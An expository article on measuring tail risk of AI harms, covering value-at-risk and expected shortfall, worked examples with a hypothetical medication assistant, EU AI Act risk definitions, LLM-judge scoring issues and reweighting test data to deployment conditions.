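# Estimating tail risk of AI harms under uncertain deployment conditions

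## Tail measures and unobserved deployment conditions

Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from rare and very bad outcomes. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, estimating it means estimating how much harm the worst small share of uses causes, where a use may be one chatbot reply, one user or one month of operation. Much of the mathematics comes from finance and insurance, where firms have to plan for their worst days. A bank can mostly see its losses, but someone who tests a language model sees the question and the answer, and usually not the other things the harm depends on: who would ask that question in real use, what that person would do with the answer, and whether a colleague would catch a mistake in between.

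The two main tail measures are value-at-risk (VaR), a threshold that the loss exceeds only in a stated small share of cases, and expected shortfall (ES), the average loss within that worst share. Many papers call ES conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

AI evaluations more often report an average, such as the share of correct answers, than a tail measure. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a system with an excellent average can still fail rarely and severely, and that when losses have a long tail, the mean does not describe what matters. Navaie's evidence on current practice is thin. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, coded by one person, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, with a confidence interval from 17% to 69%. The argument does not depend on this evidence, because arithmetic shows that very different losses can affect the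 mean equally. A loss of 100 that occurs once in 10,000 replies adds 0.01 to the mean, and so does a loss of 1 that occurs once in 100.

The average can improve while the tail gets worse. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, models a warehouse that hands its picking to AI-driven robots. Picking time usually follows the ordinary distribution for mechanical systems, but with a small probability ε it comes from a heavy-tailed one. If the robots are quicker on ordinary days, the mean picking time can fall even though the robots introduce rare failures. These are modelling assumptions, since there is almost no data on such failures. Averages over people can also hide harm to some of them. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, studied a hypothetical change to French job-search counselling and found a small average benefit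 but a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

### The loss as a function of query, output and condition

If an AI model's reply gives twice the correct dose of a drug, a nurse who checks it against the chart will discard it and lose a minute. A healthy adult at home may take the dose and feel ill for a day, and a frail patient with failing kidneys may die from it. The reply is identical in each case, so a grader cannot determine from the text alone which of these harms to record.

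The loss therefore needs three arguments:

L = ℓ(Q, Y, U)

Q is the query, Y is the model's output, and U is the unobserved condition: any fact that affects the loss but is missing from the evaluation data, such as the user's health or what the user does next. L is a number, and larger is worse. The deployment distribution, meaning the mix of queries, users and settings that the system meets in use, supplies Q and U together. The model supplies Y once it has Q. The probability of a loss above some level t is then

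P(L > t) = E[ P( ℓ(Q, Y, U) > t | Q, U ) ],

where the inner probability runs over the model's possible outputs to one query under one condition, and the outer average runs over the deployment distribution. Testing the model informs the inner part. For the outer part the evaluator needs knowledge of the users, and it has to enter before anyone takes the tail, because averaging the loss over users first makes the tail look thinner than it is.

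The set-up resembles one in finance. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) write the loss as f(x, y), where x is a decision, such as which portfolio to hold, and y is everything uncertain. Here x would be the choice of which version of a system to release. In their 2002 article on general loss distributions, they require that the probabilities of y not depend on x, and call this essential for the convexity results behind their computations. The requirement is plausible for a small investor, whose trades do not move the market. It is less plausible for an AI product, because a more fluent assistant may attract users who would otherwise have asked a pharmacist.

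### A medication assistant

The calculations use one example with invented numbers. An assistant answers questions about medicines and errs in 1% of its replies, regardless of who is asking. Of its users, 90% work under a clinician's supervision, and an error for them causes a loss of 1. Another 9% act alone, and an error causes a loss of 10. The remaining 1% act alone and are frail, and an error causes a loss of 100. A correct reply causes no loss.

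| What happens in one reply | Probability | Loss | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Error, supervised user | 0.009 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Error, user alone | 0.0009 | 10 | 0.009 |
| Error, user alone and frail | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.010 |

The mean loss is 0.028 per reply. More than a third of it comes from one reply in 10,000.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

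Fix a level α close to 1, such as 0.99. VaR at level α is the smallest number z for which the loss stays at or below z with probability at least α:

VaR(α) = min{ z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ α }

In the example P(L ≤ 0) is exactly 0.99, so VaR at 99% is 0. P(L ≤ 1) is 0.999, so VaR at 99.9% is 1. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the answer to an odd question: what is the least that one can lose in the worst cases? They thought it more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases, which is ES. Formally it is the average of VaR over all levels beyond α:

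ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

At the 99% level, the worst 1% of replies are exactly the errors, so the ES is their average loss, 0.028/0.01 = 2.8. At the 99.9% level, the worst 0.1% are the errors in replies to unsupervised users. Nine tenths of these errors have a loss of 10 and one tenth have a loss of 100, so the ES is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19.

A second invented assistant errs in 2.8% of replies but serves only supervised users. Its mean loss is also 0.028, and its VaR is 1 at both levels. The first assistant, which can kill a frail patient, therefore has the better VaR at 99% (0 against 1) and the same VaR at 99.9%. Its ES is worse at both levels, at 2.8 and 19 against 1 and 1 for the second assistant. Raising the loss to frail users from 100 to 10,000 would not change the first assistant's VaR.

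Sign and level conventions differ between papers, so it helps to check them first. Acerbi and Tasche count profits as positive and use α for the small tail probability, so their 1% level corresponds to the 99% level used here.

ES has another form, which Rockafellar and Uryasev found and which made the measure practical to compute:

ES(α) = min over c of { c + E[(L − c)⁺] / (1 − α) }

The expression (L − c)⁺ means L − c where that is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold c by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times P(L > c)/(1 − α). Raising c therefore lowers the total while the share of losses above c is greater than 1 − α, and increases it once the share is smaller. The total is lowest when c equals VaR, where the threshold plus the scaled average excess is the mean of the worst 1 − α share of losses.

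For the medication assistant at 99.9%, c = 0 gives 0.028/0.001 = 28, c = 1 gives 1 + 18 = 19, c = 10 gives 10 + 9 = 19, and c = 20 gives 28 again. The minimum is 19 for every c from 1 to 10, and VaR is the left end of that range, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's theorem. They first proved the theorem for losses whose distribution has no jumps, a condition this example is far from meeting. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the minimum also equals ES when there are jumps.

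With a sample of n losses, the expectation becomes a sample average, and the function of c is piecewise linear and convex, so a computer can easily find its minimum without knowing VaR beforehand. Because ES is the minimum, a bad guess at c can overstate ES but not understate it, which suits a cautious evaluator.

### The trap with tied losses

For a continuous distribution, ES is the average of all losses at or above VaR, and it is often defined that way. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), a machine-learning paper, starts with this definition, then gives the minimum formula as the version that holds without continuity. But harm scores for AI outputs are rarely continuous. Graders tend to use a scale with a few steps, and most outputs score zero, so many cases share the same loss.

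In the medication example, the shortcut underestimates ES at 99.9%, the level that matters most. VaR at that level is 1, and every error has a loss of at least 1, so the shortcut averages over all errors. These make up 1% of replies, ten times the 0.1% it should use. Their average loss is 2.8, while the true ES is 19. The relative error is even larger at 99%, where VaR is 0. Every reply has a loss of at least 0, so the shortcut returns the mean over all replies, 0.028, instead of 2.8.

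Counting only losses strictly above VaR corrects both figures, but only because 99% and 99.9% each happen to fall on a boundary between two groups. At 99.95%, the worst 0.05% is five replies in 10,000. One is an error to a frail user and four are errors to users who are alone, so ES is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, whereas the average loss at or above VaR is 19 and the average strictly above it is 100.

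| Level | VaR | ES | Average at or above VaR | Average strictly above VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 2.8 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 19 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 99.95% | 10 | 28 | 19 | 100 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the general rule. When the tail boundary cuts through a group of tied losses, ES takes only as much of the group as it needs to fill the share 1 − α:

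ES(α) = λ × VaR(α) + (1 − λ) × (average loss strictly above VaR), with λ = (P(L ≤ VaR(α)) − α)/(1 − α)

At 99.95%, λ is (0.9999 − 0.9995)/0.0005 = 0.8, which reproduces the 28. If no loss lies above VaR, ES equals VaR. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the same rule for equally likely scenarios, where the tail can hold a fractional number of them. With six scenarios and a level of 7/12, the tail holds two and a half scenarios, so the worst two count in full and the third worst counts for half. In practice, one can compute ES from n equally likely losses by sorting them and averaging the worst n(1 − α), including a fraction of the last one if necessary.

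VaR is ambiguous when the level falls exactly at the edge of a group. Perrier's formula takes the upper end of the range of possible thresholds, so it would give 1 at 99% and 10 at 99.9%, where the definition above gives 0 and 1. ES is the same under either choice. ES also changes smoothly with the level, while VaR can jump. Going from 99.9% to 99.91% raises ES from 19 to 20 but raises VaR from 1 to 10. For an evaluator with a coarse harm scale, this seems to me the strongest practical reason to prefer ES, since nobody can defend a choice of level to the second decimal place.

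### Adding losses together

Organisations often evaluate a system in parts. One team might score the harm from wrong advice and another the harm from leaked personal data, with the total loss for a reply being the sum of the two scores. If the risk measure is subadditive, the risk of the total loss is no greater than the sum of the risks the two teams report, so the organisation can use that sum as an upper bound. ES is subadditive, but VaR in general is not.

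Acerbi and Tasche's counterexample needs only two losses that never occur together. Suppose that each kind of harm causes a loss of 100 and occurs in 0.8% of replies, never both in the same reply. Each team finds a VaR of 0 at 99%, because 99.2% of replies cause no loss of its kind. But 1.6% of replies cause a loss of one kind or the other, so VaR for the sum is 100, which exceeds the total of the two separate VaRs. ES is 80 for each kind and 100 for the sum, which is below the separate total of 160. The shortcut from the previous section also fails here, giving 0.8 for each kind and 100 for the sum.

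In a sample, the ES of the total loss is at most the sum of the ES values for advice and privacy. The ES of the total is the average total loss over the w replies where that total is largest, which equals the average advice loss plus the average privacy loss over those same replies. The average advice loss over any w replies cannot exceed the average over the w replies that are worst for advice, and the same holds for privacy. This proof does not work for VaR, because VaR depends on where a threshold falls, and two harms that each stay just outside the worst 1% can enter it together.

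VaR behaves well for normally distributed losses, which may be why practitioners took some time to notice the problem. A loss that is zero in 99% of cases is far from normally distributed.

### Chance variation and ignorance

The table for the medication assistant describes chance variation. An evaluator who knew every probability in it exactly would still not know whether the next reply will go to a frail user and contain an error. VaR and ES summarise this variation, and more data will not reduce it. Ignorance is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, such as whether the error rate really is 1% and whether 1% of users really are alone and frail.

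A single number that averages over unknown deployment conditions hides the evaluator's uncertainty about them. Suppose the evaluator thinks the error rate is either 0.5% or 1.5%, with equal confidence in each. The probability that the next reply is wrong is then 1%, so the loss distribution for that reply is the one in the table, and ES at 99% is again 2.8. But ES is 1.4 if the rate is 0.5% and 3.7 if it is 1.5%. An evaluator who knows the rate is 1% would also report 2.8. Reporting the range of 1.4 to 3.7 alongside that figure distinguishes the two cases, which differ a great deal over a whole deployment because a wrong guess about the rate applies to every reply.

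Testing reduces some of this ignorance, but slowly in the tail. Even if a test of 10,000 replies records the type of user, which is unusual, there is about a 37% chance that it contains no error to a frail user. In that case, none of the ten worst losses is above 10, so their average, which is the estimate of ES at 99.9%, cannot exceed 10 when the true value is 19. Sarykalin and colleagues make a fair case for VaR on this ground, arguing that its estimates are generally more stable and that ES gives a good picture of extreme risk only if the estimates of the extreme losses are right. But VaR estimates are not guaranteed to be stable when losses are tied. In the example, the tenth-worst loss may be 1 or 10. Acerbi and Tasche show that at such a boundary the corresponding sample threshold keeps jumping between the two values however large the sample grows, while the average of the worst losses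 converges.

Other ignorance does not yield to sample size at all. If the logs never record whether a user is frail, a million more logs leave the share of frail users where it was. Kallus gives a clean case of this. Each person has one outcome under an old policy and another under a new one, and an experiment can only ever reveal one of the two. Suppose that both outcomes are normal with variance 1, that higher is better, and that the new policy is better on average by τ. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people is then

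τ − 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes. With ρ = 1 everyone gains τ. With ρ = −1 the worst-affected tenth do 3.5 worse than the average effect. The experimental data look the same in both cases, since they depend on the two separate distributions and never on ρ. Kallus contrasts this with finance, where the variable whose risk is at issue is always observed.

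Similarly, if an evaluator of the medication assistant cannot see its users and has no outside knowledge of the user shares, the test data support at most a range of ES values, one for each mix of users the evaluator cannot rule out.

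## Defining the loss, the unit and the tail level

The medication assistant's ES of 2.8 at the 99% level rests on five choices. The unit is one reply, and the population is all replies. Harms are not compared with what would have happened without the assistant, so every harm counts in full. An error for a frail user weighs 100 times as much as one for a supervised user, and the tail is the worst 1%. Changing any of these choices changes the figure even if the assistant stays the same. An evaluator should therefore fix them in writing before seeing results, because someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a version that looks good.

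### The unit

Suppose each reply independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful event. The probability of at least one event in n replies is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Unit | Replies | Probability of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 1 | 0.0001% |
| One user over a year | 100 | 0.01% |
| One organisation over a year | 10,000 | 1% |
| The whole service over a year | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

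All four rows describe the same system, with an expected total of about ten events a year. If failures share a cause and arrive in clusters, the last probability in the table falls while the expected number stays at ten. This complicates the analysis in the later section on total harm.

Tail measures scale differently from the mean when the unit changes. Suppose each user of the medication assistant asks 100 questions a year, errors are independent and a user's losses add up. The mean loss rises a hundredfold, from 0.028 per reply to 2.8 per user-year. ES at 99% rises only about fortyfold, from 2.8 to 113, because the tail now contains different cases. Frail users receive 1% of the worst 1% of replies but account for 63% of the worst 1% of user-years, since they make up 1% of users and 63% of them encounter at least one error in 100 questions.

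The evaluator also has to decide how losses combine within a unit. Adding them up can count the same patient's death twice. If only the worst error of the year counts, ES per user-year is 67 instead of 113.

For harms to people, the user-year is usually the better unit, because it shows whether the same few people bear most of the risk. Measuring by user-year requires logs that link replies to users, which many operators avoid keeping for privacy reasons. An evaluator with only unlinked replies can still report per-reply figures, but should not present them as the risk to an individual user.

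### Event definition under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the choice of unit can affect a company's legal duties. The EU AI Act scales those duties to the risk a system poses, and Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that this definition leaves open which event the probability refers to. It gives the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that rain fell on 40% of similar days, or that rain will fall for 40% of today, in which case some rain is almost certain. Likewise, a single interaction with an AI system is usually unlikely to cause harm, but the probability that some interaction this year will cause harm can be very high. Measuring risk per interaction also hides harms that are small each time but build up, such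 as the effect of social media posts on a user's mental health.

The company assessing the risk often has an interest in the result. Article 6(3) lets a provider with a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas classify it as lower risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating that risk, and they warn of "risk hacking", where a provider picks the interpretation that suits it. A provider could choose the per-interaction event, or collect little data and assign probability zero to any harm it has not yet observed. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This takes little work for the unit, because anyone with a per-reply rate and a number of replies can fill in the table above, provided they state the independence assumption.

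They also argue that the Act puts severity first. Article 5 bans most real-time biometric identification by police in public places because of how gravely it interferes with rights, whatever the expected harm. No court has to follow this scholarly interpretation, but it is a reason not to report only a mean. An assessor who applied it to the medication assistant would first identify the errors that can kill, then estimate how often they occur.

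### The population and the comparison without AI

The population is the set of uses from which the tail is taken. Suppose the operator starts sending appointment reminders through the medication assistant, which doubles the number of replies and adds no errors. Errors now make up 0.5% of replies, so half of the worst 1% is harmless, and ES at 99% falls from 2.8 to 1.4 even though no patient is safer. Conversely, restricting the population to unsupervised users raises ES at 99% to 19. The evaluator therefore has to choose which uses to include before estimating how often each kind occurs, which the next section covers.

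*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an evaluation procedure, not yet validated in practice, that requires a stated denominator for every rate. It distinguishes between decisions an AI system influenced, decisions affected by a failure, and decisions followed by harm. It measures loss as the loss with the AI minus the loss under a stated alternative without it. This difference can be negative, since people also make mistakes without AI.

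"The tail compared with no AI" can mean the difference between the ES with the assistant and the ES without it, or the ES of the extra loss the assistant causes. Suppose that without the assistant users would look up doses themselves, and would err at the same 1% rate with the same consequences. ES at 99% is then 2.8 either way, so the difference is zero. The ES of the extra loss depends on how the two kinds of mistake are related. If they are unrelated, 99% of the assistant's errors reach someone who would otherwise have got the dose right, and the ES of the extra loss is again about 2.8. If the same questions cause both, the extra loss is always zero. As with Kallus's two policies, we cannot tell from the data which is true.

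A regulator can use the difference between two ES values to see whether the worst outcomes are getting worse overall, and the ES of the difference to see how badly the change hurts the people it hurts most. An evaluator can estimate the first from separate data on each arrangement, but can usually only bound the second.

### The severity scale

ES is an average, so it depends on the distances between severities, while VaR depends only on their order. If g is a continuous, strictly increasing rescaling that covers the whole number line, the VaR of g(L) is g applied to the VaR of L. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) calls this property ordinal covariance. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) proves that, conversely, a measure with this property under every continuous increasing rescaling must be a quantile, in a general sense that allows for ambiguous probabilities.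 ES is not a quantile even in this sense, so it lacks the property.

We can see the effect by replacing the medication assistant's losses of 1, 10 and 100 with grades 1, 2 and 3, and comparing the assistant with a hypothetical alternative. The alternative also errs in 1% of replies, but 85% of its errors are grade 1 and 15% are grade 2.

| | Grade 1 or worse | Grade 2 or worse | Grade 3 | ES at 99%, losses 1, 10, 100 | ES at 99%, grades 1, 2, 3 |
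|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication assistant | 1% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 2.80 | 1.11 |
| Alternative | 1% | 0.15% | 0% | 2.35 | 1.15 |

The alternative is safer on the first scale and more dangerous on the second. If graders have only ranked the harms, neither ES means much, and the evaluator should report the three exceedance probabilities instead. Srivastava recommends this for harms without a measured severity, and breaks each probability into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure causes harm, and the chance that the harm reaches the grade. For grade 3 in the medication example, the product is 0.01 × 1 × 0.01, or one reply in 10,000.

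Exceedance probabilities are sometimes enough to compare two systems without deciding how far apart the grades are. If one system's exceedance probability is no higher than the other's at every grade, its VaR is no higher at any level. Its ES is also no higher under any increasing scale, because ES averages VaR. In the table the probabilities cross, so someone has to judge how many grade 2 harms are as bad as one grade 3 harm.

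People usually make that judgement in money, and courts have already set amounts for some harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 for unlawfully transferring a person's data. But the Commission has held that effects on fundamental rights cannot be quantified, at least in money. Several scholars propose coarse scales with geometric steps, much like 1, 10 and 100. These are easy to use, but the step size is a value judgement that strongly affects the result. The scale in the medication example is hard to defend because it treats an error that may kill as equal to 100 lost minutes of a nurse's time. Raising that weight from 100 to 10,000 raises ES at 99.9% from 19 to 1,009.

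Graders should also score severity separately from likelihood. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely a reply is to harm a particular user and how severe the harm would be on separate seven-point scales. If a single "risk" score combines the two, frequency enters ES twice, through the grader's score and through the share of cases in the tail.

### The tail level

The level determines which harms the tail contains. Over ten million replies, the medication assistant's tail at the 99% per-reply level is 100,000 replies and includes all errors, most of them trivial. At 99.99%, the tail is 1,000 replies and contains only the errors affecting frail users, and ES is 100.

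It makes sense to choose a tail share close to how often the harm of concern might plausibly occur, but the evaluator then has to check whether the data can support that choice. A test of 1,000 replies puts an average of ten beyond the 99% level, but only 0.1 beyond the 99.99% level. An evaluator who moves to 95% because the sample is small ends up estimating a milder harm. Srivastava would report a tail measure only when there is a defensible loss distribution, and would otherwise describe the loss under a stated severe scenario without giving a probability. That description is less informative than a good ES estimate, but better than an ES estimate made without a defensible loss distribution.

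### SHARP as a worked case

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied ES to social harm from language models. It gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to eleven models, and three language-model judges scored each reply without knowing which model wrote it. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

The scores feed four indices between 0 and 1, for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether the reply is factually sound). A formula that leans towards the harshest judge combines the three judges' scores on each index. The loss, which they call cumulative log-risk, is the sum

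L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄),

where h₁ to h₄ are the combined indices, and a constant of 0.000001 inside each logarithm keeps it finite. If the indices were probabilities of independent failures, 1 − e⁻ᴸ would be the probability of at least one failure. Abhishek and colleagues are clear that the indices are not calibrated probabilities, and they describe L as meaningful only for ordering replies.

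Their main measure is nonetheless the ES of L at 95%, which averages the worst losses and so depends on how far apart they are. Using the logarithm builds in strong assumptions about those distances. Raising an index from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.69 to the loss, the same as raising it from 0 to 0.5. An index of exactly 1 adds 13.8, but this number is set entirely by the small constant and would be 6.9 if the constant were 0.001.

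| Model | Mean log-risk | ES of log-risk at 95% | ES at 95% on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

The last column applies the same measure to 1 − e⁻ᴸ, which ranks the replies in the same order as L. But Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower ES than Qwen3-235B on one scale and a higher ES on the other. The gaps are tiny, but this is the reversal from the previous table, now in real data. The scale also affects how different the models look. Llama's ES is five times Claude Sonnet 4.5's in log-risk and 1.3 times on the 0–1 scale.

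The published figures do not support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly equal means, and their ES values differ by 8%. They are the only pair that swaps places when the eleven models are ranked by ES instead of the mean. Every pair whose ES differs more than twofold also differs at least 2.8-fold in the mean. The stronger finding is that some models' losses are much more concentrated than others'. The worst 5% of prompts account for about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total log-risk but only a fifth of Llama's, so fixing a few kinds of failure would help Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more.

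That worst 5% is about 45 prompts from a fixed list, with one reply to each, rather than the worst 5% of use. The list gives a common question the same weight as a rare one, and a prompt that draws a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts will usually look harmless. Refusals can also lower the measured harm, even when they leave a user without help. Abhishek and colleagues say they are not estimating real-world harm rates.

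Two models can rank differently on a prompt list and in real use. Suppose sensitive prompts like these make up 1% of a service's traffic and everything else is harmless. The worst 5% of use then includes all the sensitive prompts, so its ES depends only on the mean log-risk on the list and equals one fifth of it (0.01/0.05). This gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ES of 0.090 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.093, the reverse of their order by ES on the list.

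### How the scoring model affects the tail

Dropping one judge at a time changed the SHARP ranking little. Dropping GPT-5.1 left it unchanged, and dropping either of the other two judges reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. The judges agreed less about which prompts had the worst replies, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.70. Dropping judges can reveal that one scores differently from the rest, but it cannot reveal a fault that all three share, and the study included no human ratings for comparison.

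Shared faults are likely enough to matter. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language-model judges avoided the ends of the scale. In the medication example, a judge who never goes above 10 would cut ES at 99.9% from 19 to 10. Judges can also agree when the scale is faulty. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found high agreement among language models on most items of a rating instrument, even though the grades on some items did not work as ordered steps.

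In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with ratings by people experienced in the relevant occupation, on 4,501 AI replies to workplace tasks. Most judges put the replies in roughly the right order, but the share they rated acceptable (7 or more out of 9) ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. One judge's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', yet it accepted 78.4% of replies because its scores bunched near the threshold. The ratings were of work quality, not harm, and only one worker rated each reply. But an exceedance probability is also a share of cases past a threshold, so reporting it instead of ES does not remove the problem.

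A judge's severity may distort comparisons between systems less than absolute figures. In a study of essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity mattered for absolute uses of scores, but could not show that correcting for it changed which judges ranked as most accurate. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which can separate a judge's severity from the quality of what it scores. The model estimates the judge's severity, the item's difficulty and the spacing of the grades together, so it does not assume that the steps between grades are equal. However, the estimated spacing describes how judges use the grades and does not measure how much worse one harm is than another.

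For absolute figures, the evaluator needs human ratings and should calibrate to the quantity they will report. When Lyu and Thompson corrected the judges' average scores and then applied the threshold, the typical error in the share of acceptable replies was 10.7 percentage points. Directly calibrating the probability of passing the threshold reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. A constant fitted to the workers' ratings did about as well without any judge, so the accuracy came from the human ratings. For a tail estimate, those ratings have to include severe cases, and a random sample of replies will contain very few.

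## Describing the conditions of deployment

The medication example simply assumes its shares of supervised, unsupervised and frail users. An evaluator of a real product has to estimate such shares, and no single source covers everything that matters. Splitting the deployment distribution into parts makes it easier to see which source can inform which part:

P(setting, user, query) = P(setting) × P(user | setting) × P(query | user, setting)

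Sales records show how many hospitals and how many households have the product. Health statistics or a survey can supply the share of frail people in each setting. Chat logs show what people ask, though usually not what kind of person is asking. An evaluator who multiplies shares from separate sources has to assume how they are related, for instance that frail users ask the same questions as everyone else. Each such assumption belongs in the written description of the deployment.

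### Sources and their gaps

Logs from an earlier version of the product are usually the best evidence on queries, because they contain what real users typed. But even a developer rarely uses all of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used logs from OpenAI's ChatGPT but excluded users who had not agreed to the use of their data, temporary chats, business accounts, access through other companies' software and every conversation with an attached file. For a medication assistant, the riskiest conversations may be those with a photographed prescription attached. Logs also stop when the user closes the window, so they rarely show whether anyone took the dose discussed.

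A small trial can fill in those facts, since the organisers know who is taking part and can ask afterwards what happened. But its size means it may miss frail users. Even if a trial recruits 300 users at random, there is a 5% chance that none of them is frail, and organisers often exclude frail people to protect them. Surveys reach more people and can include questions about whether a user lives alone or checks answers with a pharmacist. However, what people report may differ from what they do, and very ill people are less likely to respond.

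Incident reports describe actual harm, so they are good evidence that a dangerous condition exists. They are poor evidence of how common it is, because they don't include the total number of uses and because severe harms are more likely to be reported. Suppose people report 10% of the medication assistant's errors with frail users, 1% of its errors with other unsupervised users and 0.1% of its errors with supervised users. Errors with frail users then make up 36% of the reports, although they are only 1% of the errors.

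Expert judgement is often the only evidence available about conditions that have not arisen yet. A pharmacist can list the situations in which a doubled dose kills, but their guess at how many users are in those situations is less reliable, because it draws on patients who did ask a pharmacist.

### Public chat data

Evaluators outside the company usually don't have access to its logs, so many use public collections of chats. The best known is WildChat, for which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes it as probably the best public dataset, but not a representative sample of ChatGPT users. Those users are probably less technical than people who find a chatbot on a site for machine-learning models.

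WildChat contains little information about individual users. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users in the larger release have only one conversation, so the dataset cannot support an estimate of risk per user-year. Users are also hard to identify, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which links conversations by scrambled IP address, treats its user-level results with caution. It also excludes data from September 2024 onwards because they contain huge spikes of near-identical prompts that look automated.

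Repetition makes the dataset look more informative than it is. When *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) filtered out frequently repeated queries, the remaining English conversations fell from 1,016,665 to 247,830. Other filters remove the cases a tail estimate needs most. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded adversarial and explicit conversations before sampling, which suited its study of ordinary failures.

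Combining several public datasets does not solve the problem, because each reflects how its creators found their users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) notes that people in the LMSYS dataset came to compare models, so they asked shorter questions with more edge cases. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to predict which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

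### Reweighting a test set

An evaluator who knows how a test set differs from use can correct for it. Let p(g) be the share of condition g in use and q(g) its share in the test set. Each test case under condition g gets the weight

w = p(g)/q(g),

and the estimated mean loss is (1/n) × Σ wᵢLᵢ. ES works as it does for unweighted losses, except that the weights of the worst cases, not their number, have to add up to n(1 − α). Suppose a test of the medication assistant has 10,000 replies and deliberately includes many unsupervised users.

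| Condition | Share of use | Share of test set | Weight | Expected errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60 |
| Alone | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | 30 |
| Alone and frail | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 10 |

The weighted mean loss in this test is (90 + 90 + 100)/10,000 = 0.028, which is the true value. Without weights it would be 0.136, nearly five times as high. ES at 99.9% is the mean loss over the worst cases with a total weight of 10. The ten errors to frail users contribute a weight of 1 and the thirty errors to users who are alone contribute 9, so ES is (1 × 100 + 9 × 10)/10 = 19, which also matches the true value.

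Unequal weights usually cost precision. The standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 7,257. If losses varied equally under all conditions, the weighted mean would be about as precise as a mean of 7,257 unweighted cases. But losses in the medication example vary far more for frail users, so the effective sample size can mislead. Consider a second test in which 99% of the replies are to supervised users, 0.9% to users who are alone and 0.1% to frail users. Its effective sample size of 5,500 looks acceptable, but it contains only ten replies to frail users. There is a 90% chance that all ten are correct, in which case the data contain no loss of 100. Evaluators should therefore report how many observed cases a tail measure is based on.

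If a condition is missing from the test set, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. In practice, software rescales the weights of the conditions that are present. A medication test without frail users would then give an ES at 99.9% of about 9.2 instead of 19, with an adequate effective sample size and no warning. Knowing that 1% of users are frail is not enough to correct the estimate, because the error rate for them is still unknown. ES could be anywhere from 9.1, if the assistant never errs for them, to 100, if it errs in a tenth or more of its replies to them. The evaluator has to collect the missing cases, use an error rate from other users and state that assumption, or report the range.

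Reweighting also assumes that cases under the same recorded condition have the same distribution of losses in the test as in use. Suh and Chang's results cast doubt on this for chat data. They selected subsets from three pairs of datasets so that each pair matched on what users were trying to do, topic, how users followed up, and length. A classifier could still tell the two datasets in a pair apart 75% to 83% of the time, only 3 to 6 percentage points less than before matching. The remaining differences may not affect harm, but an evaluator cannot assume that datasets matched on topic also match in other ways.

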